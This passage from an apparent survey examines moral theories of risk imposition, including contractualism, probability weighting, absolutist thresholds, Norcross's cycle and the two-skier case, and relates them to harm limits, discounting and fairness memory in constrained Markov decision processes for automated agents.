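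*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises a further difficulty for ex ante contractualism. People commonly think that the victims of useful but risky activities should receive compensation. The article argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why, whereas a view that counts the complaint of the person actually hurt can.

### Identified and statistical victims

The two views also differ on whether to favour a known victim. In another of Frick's examples, a miner called Jones is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. Spending the same money on mine safety would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, saving two lives on average. The ex ante view favours rescuing Jones, because he would otherwise die for certain, while a rescue would lower each other miner's chance of survival by only 2 percentage points compared with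 spending the money on safety.

Frick thinks the ex post view requires us to let Jones die, because two deaths outweigh one. Rüger answers that two is only the average number of deaths to expect. The chance that at least two miners would die without the safety work is about 60%, and an ex post contractualist can take that into account.

With 1,000 other miners, the rescue would lead to 20 deaths on average. Frick agrees that at some such number Jones should be left to die, and he justifies this with a separate principle about overall well-being. Rüger finds this ad hoc, and notes that ex post contractualists could borrow the same principle. To apply it, a designer would add a cap on expected total harm to the individual limits. The cap is easy to write down, but here it conflicts with the individual limits, and the designer still has to decide which to relax.

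This problem recurs in public health. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's observation that helping the people at greatest risk may save fewer lives than slightly lowering everyone's risk. He finds that ex ante contractualism fits many intuitions about such cases but perhaps cannot fit them all.

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, gives an ex post argument for favouring known people. An agent must either aim a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at a person and pull the trigger once, or destroy an opaque box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. The expected loss is one sixth of a life either way. Zameska would destroy the box, because contractualism requires an agent to justify itself to actual people. If the box is empty,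 an agent that chose the revolver has put a real person at risk without protecting anyone.

If the modeller lists the possible occupant as a party, none of the acceptability measures so far can distinguish the two options, because both give one party a one-in-six chance of death. To distinguish them, the modeller would have to record whether each party certainly exists. The argument also assumes that morality rests entirely on the relationship between actual people. Someone who bases morality on the harm itself has no reason to prefer either option.

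### What people accept, and how they perceive risk

Existing institutions follow no single rule. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, observes that democracies usually insist on equal treatment ex post. Two Americans with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same federal income tax, and would not be satisfied with a lottery for tax rates. But Americans also accept random tax audits, airport screening and calls for jury service, and the United States drafted men for the Vietnam War by lottery. Randomised medical trials give patients equal chances but unequal treatments, though modern medical ethics allows them only when doctors do not know enough to prefer one treatment. People therefore tolerate some ex post inequality, but we can't infer how much from these practices, since an audit is a far smaller burden than a death.

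Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, try to explain why people prefer some ways of spreading a fixed risk to others. They borrow probability weighting from behavioural economics, on which people treat a probability $p$ as if it were $w(p)$. Small probabilities feel larger than they are and large ones feel smaller. A common formula for this is

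$$w(p)=e^{-\beta(-\ln p)^{\alpha}},\qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

If a policy gives person $i$ a probability $p_i$ of harm, and the probabilities add up to a fixed total $r$, the perceived total harm is $\sum_iw(p_i)$. Heidari and colleagues prove that the distribution with the lowest perceived total puts a sizeable, equal risk on a limited group, possibly a smaller risk on one more person, and none on anyone else. When $r=1$ and $\beta=1$, the perceived total is lowest when a coin toss decides which of two people is harmed. The table shows the perceived total for $\alpha=0.5$.

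| One unit of harm, shared equally by | Perceived total harm |
|---|---|
| 1 person, for certain | 1.00 |
| 2 people | 0.87 |
| 3 people | 1.05 |
| 100 people | 11.70 |

The prediction reverses for benefits. A small total benefit seems largest when everyone has an equal chance of getting it, while a large total benefit seems largest when some people are certain to get it and the rest enter a lottery. Some American states allocate hunting permits in the second way, by guaranteeing them to applicants who have missed out often enough and raffling the rest.

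Heidari and colleagues cite several policies on harm as suggestive evidence. American men could once be drafted at any time between the ages of 18 and 26. The government later called 20-year-olds first, in an order set by a lottery of birthdays, which concentrated the risk and shortened the wait. Some states carried out lethal injections with two sets of syringes and two operators. A computer chose which set reached the prisoner and then erased the record, so each operator had a 50% chance of having killed the prisoner, as the model predicts for one unit of guilt.

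The model fits less closely than these examples suggest. With the same settings and a large total, the model's ideal gives each person at risk a 78% chance of harm, so a government that needed 1,000 conscripts would put about 1,284 men at risk. (The published formula for this ratio gives its logarithm instead.) With $\beta=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.5$, harming one person for certain has a lower perceived total than a coin toss between two (1 versus 1.32), so the preference for an intermediate group disappears.

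The model also conflicts with the intuition that motivates it. Heidari and colleagues start from the intuition that singling out one victim seems blatantly unfair. Yet in the table, the perceived harm of a lottery among 100 people is almost twelve times that of naming the victim. In one of their hypothetical examples, a company's toxic waste either kills three people living nearby or gives each of three million people a one-in-a-million chance of death. With the same settings, the perceived harm is 3 deaths in the first case and about 73,000 in the second. The worry about identifiable victims must come from something other than probability weighting.

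### Norcross's cases

People sometimes neglect small risks and sometimes exaggerate them. Beckers and colleagues describe a driverless car that can travel at the speed limit, with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash, or at 80% of it, with half that chance. A safe trip is worth 1 at the speed limit and 0.9 at the lower speed, and a fatal crash is worth minus a million. The expected values are about 0 at the speed limit and 0.4 at the lower speed, but most people would want the faster car even after hearing the odds, because they treat the risk as zero. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans exaggerated the danger of flying and drove instead, and more people died as a result. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people tend to neglect small risks they know from experience and exaggerate ones they know from descriptions, though a recent disaster can change this.

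They use this to answer a puzzle from Alastair Norcross, who compares three events. In A, one person dies prematurely. In B, five million people have moderate headaches. In C, five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death. Norcross claims that most people judge A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, which is a cycle.

No fixed value for a headache makes these judgements consistent with expected total harm. If one death is worse than five million headaches, a headache is less than a five-millionth as bad as a death. But C causes five deaths on average, so if B is worse than C, a headache is more than a millionth as bad.

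But the stories behind the judgements differ. Norcross supports the claim that B is worse than C by imagining five million people driving to buy headache medicine, a familiar risk that they ignore. He supports the claim that C is worse than A by imagining a poisonous gas spreading over a city, which is new and frightening. Beckers and colleagues conclude that there is no cycle, because people weight the same probability differently in the two versions of C. This explanation is plausible, but a weighting function that changes with the story can fit almost any set of answers unless there is a way to predict in advance which risks people will ignore.

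### From explanation to justification

Even a correct account of these preferences would not show that a limit should follow them. Norcross's two versions of C differ only in how people feel about the danger, and five people die on average in both. Heidari and colleagues call their analysis purely interpretive and recommend no policy. They note that experts disagree about whether governments should spend money protecting people from mainly imaginary risks.

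Part of the disagreement goes away if the modeller separates fear from the feared event. A young man who spends eight years wondering whether the army will call him up suffers during those years, whether or not it does. That suffering belongs in his entry in the harm vector, at its actual size. An executioner's lasting doubt also belongs in the harm vector. A mistaken belief about a probability counts only if it causes distress or changes what people do.

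Putting the weighting function into the constraint would have bad results whether the function overweights small risks or ignores them. With the settings in the table, a cap of 1 on perceived harm would let an agent name one victim out of 100 people but forbid it to choose the victim by a fair lottery. If the function instead treated one-in-a-million risks as zero, the agent could impose such a risk on any number of people, for any reward, and perceived harm would still be zero.

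## Over what stretch of time a limit applies

Small risks add up over time as well as over people. Suppose an agent's work takes 100 steps, and each step has an independent 1% chance of killing somebody. The chance of at least one death is then

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

A limit of 1% per step allows all of this work, but a limit of 10% on the whole run allows only ten such steps. To keep the overall risk to 1%, the agent would have to limit each step's risk to about 0.01%. Likewise, a British worker who spent 40 years at HSE's upper limit of 1 in 1,000 a year would have about a 4% chance of dying from the work.

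A whole-run limit can also allow what a per-step limit forbids, because the agent can save its allowed harm for the steps where it earns the most. Suppose road 1 earns the carrier 10 on the first day but 16 on the second. With a cap of one expected unit of harm over the run, the carrier takes the detour first and road 1 second, and earns 20. With a cap of half a unit each day, the best it can do is choose road 1 or the detour with equal probability each day, which earns 17 on average for the same total expected harm.

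How strict a per-step limit is also depends on how long a step lasts. If a designer switches an agent from daily to hourly decisions and keeps the limit at 1% per step, the agent is now allowed a risk of about 21% a day.

### Processes with no end

In a process that never ends, a constant risk at every step makes harm certain eventually. To stay under a cap on the chance that anybody ever dies, the agent must therefore keep reducing its risks, for example by halving them every year. Designers usually limit the long-run average harm per step instead. But a finite amount of harm adds nothing to that average, so a carrier that took road 1 for its first thousand days and the detour every day after that would have an average of zero.

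The average may also differ between runs. Suppose the carrier may do an average of half a unit of harm a day, and it tosses a coin on the first day to decide whether to take road 1 or the detour every day. Its expected average is half a unit, but in half of all runs village 1 suffers a unit of harm every day. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, study a stricter limit, under which the average within a run must meet the limit with probability one. Tossing a new coin each day satisfies it, because the long-run average is then half a unit with probability one. They find that the two limits are equivalent for some classes of process but lead to different policies in many others. In *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991), they prove that if at least one policy meets the stricter limit, the agent can get as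 close as it likes to the best reward with a fixed rule that uses only the current state.

### Two skiers

An absolutist moral theory forbids certain kinds of act whatever the consequences. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, ask how such a theory should apply when an agent is unsure whether an act is of the forbidden kind. Forbidding every act with the slightest chance of killing an innocent person would rule out driving a car, while forbidding only acts that are certain to do so would rule out almost nothing. The natural compromise is to forbid acts whose chance of killing an innocent person is above some threshold, such as 10%.

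Their objection to the threshold uses two skiers on separate paths, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. The marksman's moral theory allows killing deliberate attackers but never people who endanger others without knowing it. Suppose each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent in this sense. The marksman may shoot the first skier and may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is $1-0.92^2$, or about 15%, so the marksman may not shoot both. If the threshold instead applies to each shot separately, the marksman may kill both with two bullets but not with a single bullet that hits both.

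In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) states that if it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. The "whether or not" conditions are needed because cutting either of two wires alone might defuse a bomb, while cutting both sets it off. Shooting one skier and shooting the other are not connected in this way, because shooting one does not affect whether the other is innocent.

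### Judging the whole policy

A constrained Markov decision process avoids this problem because its limit applies to policies instead of single acts. With a threshold of 10% for the whole run, the marksman may shoot either skier but not both. Shooting the second is permissible only if the marksman spares the first, so Huemer's principle no longer applies. But ten people then die in the other avalanche. If two marksmen each shot one skier, both would comply with the limit, and everyone in the avalanches' path would live.

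Huemer tests this answer on criminal trials. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 1 in 100,000. If the risk in each case is just under that level, a million convictions would almost certainly include an innocent person, so a 1% threshold for the whole policy would forbid the court system. If the limit applies to all juries' convictions together, each conviction reduces the risk allowed in the next, and the standard of proof rises towards certainty. If it applies to each jury's convictions separately, a jury that has already accepted a 4% chance of innocence in one trial may need 99% certainty in the next, where a new jury would need only 95%.

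The developer of a software agent has to make the same choice. If the limit applies to each run, an agent that starts a new run every morning gets a new allowance each day, and a thousand copies get a thousand allowances. Judging whole policies removes the inconsistency, but whether an act is permissible then depends on where a run begins and ends and on whose acts belong to it. A limit tied to the people at risk, such as a cap on each resident's total risk per year from all copies, is harder to evade than one tied to the agent's schedule, because restarting the software doesn't reset the yearly total.

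Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, also focus on the people at risk, applying the threshold separately to each person whom the agent might wrong. Each skier's risk is 8%, so the marksman may shoot both, with one bullet or two. The puzzle returns if one person faces several such risks. Huemer also objects that this approach does not limit the total harm. In his example, a soldier can end a just war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian, or by destroying a randomly chosen one of ten cities, each with a million people. With a threshold of 10% per person, the soldier must destroy the city.

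In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney proposes judging each choice separately. He argues that this fits the spirit of deontological theories, which forbid telling a lie now even to avoid telling five equally wrong lies later. A marksman who hits both skiers with one bullet has then made two choices and carried them out with one movement. But if the marksman can only hit both or neither, there is just one choice, and its 15% risk is too high. So shooting both with one bullet is permissible only if the marksman could also have shot them separately. Tarsney accepts this drawback, and admits that he has no worked-out way to tell one choice from two, which may be fatal to his proposal. For an agent that acts many times, his view amounts to a per-step limit, which again allows the 63% risk.

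Another approach drops the threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a scheme in which killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000, while the total value of saving lives can never exceed 100. No number of lives then justifies a certain killing, but enough lives can justify a risk of up to 10%. Suppose saving ten people is worth 60, saving twenty is worth 90, and each skier has a 5% chance of being innocent. One shot is worth $60-50=10$, but two are worth $90-100=-10$, so the marksman should shoot only one skier. This is not a contradiction, because the second shot adds too little value once the first group is safe. But whether to save a group still depends on how many people the agent has already saved, so the designer must decide when to start counting.

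### Discounting a harm budget

Many methods for unending processes limit a discounted total of harm:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Bigr]\le d,$$

where $c$ is the harm to all parties in one step. With $\gamma=0.95$, harm at step 50 counts for $0.95^{50}$, or 7.7%, of its size. An agent with a budget of one unit could do 13 units of harm at step 50 if it had done none before.

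The method of Sootla and colleagues, which tracks the remaining allowance, shows how this works. If $z_t$ is the allowance before step $t$ and $c_t$ is the harm done in that step, the update is

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma}.$$

At a factor of 0.95, an unused allowance grows by about 5% per step, like savings that earn interest.

Their model has separate discount factors for harm and for the task. If the designer discounts only harm, the agent gains by postponing it. If discounted harm is capped at one unit, the carrier could take road 1 on the second day, which counts as 0.95 units, and also on the first day with probability 0.05. It would earn 14.3 instead of 14 and do 1.05 units of harm on average. If the designer discounts reward at the same rate, the carrier gains nothing by waiting, but the limit still allows more harm if it happens later.

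The main reason to discount harm, as with reward, is convenience, since discounting keeps the total finite over infinitely many steps. There is a better reason when the process might stop. If it has a 5% chance of ending after each step, it reaches step 50 with probability $0.95^{50}$, so discounting harm by a factor of 0.95 per step gives the expected total of undiscounted harm. The discount factor is then a property of the process that the designer can estimate. Discounting can also make sense when money can compensate for the harm, because a fund set aside today may grow enough to pay for crop damage in ten years.

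Neither reason supports treating a later death as less serious in itself. A person who dies at step 50 loses as much as one who dies at step 1. Uncertainty about the future doesn't justify discounting either, because the transition probabilities should already include it and discounting would count it twice. The discount factor may also have effects the designer didn't intend. With daily steps and a factor of 0.95, a harm two weeks away counts about half as much as the same harm today.

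A designer can avoid discounting harm by limiting the undiscounted total over a fixed period, such as a year. A rolling limit on the harm in any 30 consecutive days prevents the agent from using up one month's allowance on the last day of the month and the next month's allowance a day later. However, the state must then include a record of the harm in the past 29 days. The designer could also discount reward but not harm. If the process never ends, a cap on total harm would then force the agent to reduce its expected harm towards zero over time.

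### When a limit fails partway through

If the limit allows each village one expected unit of harm, the carrier may toss one coin to choose the route for both days. Once the coin has sent both loads past village 1, that village's expected harm is 2, even though the carrier is following a plan that met the limit before the toss.

On the second morning, with one load delivered, the carrier could keep to the plan, solve the problem again with a fresh tolerance of one unit per village, or deduct the harm already done from the original tolerance and work with the remainder.

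| Method | Harm if heads | Harm if tails | Expected harm | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the plan | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 19 |
| Solve again with a fresh limit | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | 19.5 |
| Deduct the harm already done | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 19 |

The fresh limit breaks the original one because it doesn't count harm from previous days, so the carrier takes road 1 every morning. Over a longer job, village 1 could suffer a unit of harm every day. Keeping to the plan makes sense if the limit is meant to give each village a fair chance, but deducting past harm works better if the limit is meant to protect villages from the harm they actually suffer.

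Deducting actual harm can go wrong when harm depends on luck. In the earlier example of leaking loads, which do two units of harm half the time, suppose the cap is one expected unit in total. The carrier takes road 1 on the first day. If the load doesn't leak, the whole allowance remains, so the carrier takes road 1 again. If the load leaks, the carrier is over the limit, and even the detour can't bring it back under. Averaged over both cases, the expected harm for the run is 1.5 units. Deducting the expected harm of each route the carrier takes fixes this. The first load then uses up the allowance whether or not it leaks, so the carrier takes the detour on the second day.

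Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the difficulty can arise even when only one policy meets the limit. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through his example. The process has an even chance of going to a region where the agent has no choices and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise the agent chooses between a cautious option, which earns \$10 per step, and a bold one, which earns \$20 per step and leads to bad states 10% of the time. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. The bold option would bring it to 15%, so the agent must plan to take the cautious one. But once the agent reaches the choice, it knows it has avoided the first region, and the bold option's 10% is within the limit. The plan that was best at the start is no longer best from that point, which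 violates Bellman's principle of optimality.

Chong and colleagues restore a form of the principle by adjusting the limit along the way. The unlucky region exceeds the limit by 7.5 percentage points, and both branches are equally likely, so an agent that reaches the choice has an allowance of $12.5-7.5=5\%$. The original plan is optimal for that allowance. This method carries the budget forward but also counts harm that would have occurred in other possible runs. In the carrier's single toss, village 1 has an allowance of 2 after heads because it would have suffered nothing after tails, so the carrier keeps to its plan.

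The adjusted limit can become absurdly loose. In another of their examples, a person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time, on average, and has a tiny chance of winning the lottery. A person who doesn't win and spends carefully is broke 20% of the time. If the chance of winning is 1 in 1,000, a winner could be broke all the time and the average would still be only 20.08%, so the best plan is to squander the winnings if that is more fun. When the bad state is harm to other people, the limit protects them least in the situations the agent is least likely to meet.

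Haviv favours limits that must hold in every run, apart from runs with zero probability. A policy that meets such a limit at the start also meets it in every state the agent may reach. This rules out squandering the winnings, but no policy complies in Haviv's own example, because half of all runs end up in the region with 20%. Chong and colleagues conclude that a limit should cover only what the agent's decisions can affect. The agent could then choose the bold option whether it decides in advance or on arrival.

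This rule is sensible when harm comes from bad luck, but a designer has to apply it to the whole run. A carrier that sold its off-road truck on the first day can't take the detour on the second. If the limit covered only what the carrier can still affect, it would allow harm that the carrier itself made unavoidable.

### Memory and fairness

A series of decisions can end fairly but be unfair along the way. Alamdari and colleagues compare two plans for sending 80,000 doses of vaccine to two countries over four months. Under the first, country A receives 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B receives the same in each of the last two. Under the second, each country receives 10,000 a month. Each country gets 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, B waits two months for its first dose.

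They say fairness can be judged at the end, at regular intervals, at every step, or whenever some condition holds, such as after every million doses. If the carrier takes one load down each road, the villages are equal at the end, but after the first day one has suffered a unit more than the other. If the gap had to stay below one unit at every step, the carrier couldn't use either road on the first day.

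The designer must also decide whether unfairness in opposite directions cancels out. If village 1 is worse off one month and village 2 the next, adding up the monthly gaps counts both months as unfair, while adding up how far each village was above or below the average could give zero for both villages. The second method requires recording which village was worse off each month, not just the size of the gap.

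Alamdari and colleagues also prove when a finite memory can track how each party is doing. The measure of each party's position must have finitely many possible values, and a machine with finitely many internal states must be able to compute the current value by reading the history. Running totals that can grow forever don't meet these conditions, but a finite memory can track them in runs of limited length.

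Their learning algorithm, FairQCM, uses the designer's knowledge of how the memory works. After each real step, it calculates what the same step would have meant with other records, and also learns from those imagined cases. In one simulation, a server gave out 100 doughnuts, one at a time, to five customers who were not always at the counter. In another, a bank lent to two groups over 40 steps. FairQCM achieved fairer results than the other learning methods in both simulations, and every method in the lending test reached the required 10% profit.

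Kumar and Yeoh propose a fading record for longer runs in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*. If $u_t$ is what a party receives at step $t$, the record is

$$Z_t=\gamma_p Z_{t-1}+u_t.$$

A factor $\gamma_p$ of 0 keeps only the present step in the record, and a factor of 1 keeps every step in full. For any factor below 1, the record cannot exceed $u_{\max}/(1-\gamma_p)$, where $u_{\max}$ is the most a party can receive in one step. With a factor of 0.95 and at most one unit per step, the record's maximum is 20, however long the run. The record gives less weight to older events, whereas a discounted harm budget gives less weight to later ones.

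They also argue that people judge this way, because people tend to forgive old wrongs. A full record can be unfair to participants who joined earlier. If Alice is the only participant for ten steps and then Bob joins, an agent with a full record may give everything to Bob until he catches up.

In their experiment, an agent gave two items per step to ten recipients, two of whom consistently gained more from each item than most of the others. The runs lasted from 100 to 10,000 steps. An agent without memory produced very unequal results at every length. An agent with a full record did well in runs of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than the agent without memory. Agents with fading records still learned fair policies in the longest runs, and a factor of 0.99 worked well for both welfare functions tested.

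The full record may have failed partly because of how the test was designed. Every agent trained for a million steps in total, which allows 10,000 runs of 100 steps but only 100 runs of 10,000 steps. The agent with a full record therefore had few chances to learn what to do with large totals. More training might have helped. So might a record of how far each recipient was ahead of the worst-off one, which Alamdari and colleagues tried in their shorter runs.

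A fading record is also less suitable for harm than for benefits. It may be fair to forget a noisy night after a month, but a worker's record of exposure to a poison should fade no faster than the body recovers. A limit on a fading record caps the rate of harm but not the total. Suppose the record fades by 5% a day and no village's record may exceed 1.5. Once village 1's record has built up, the carrier can do another unit of harm to that village every 22 days for as long as it operates.
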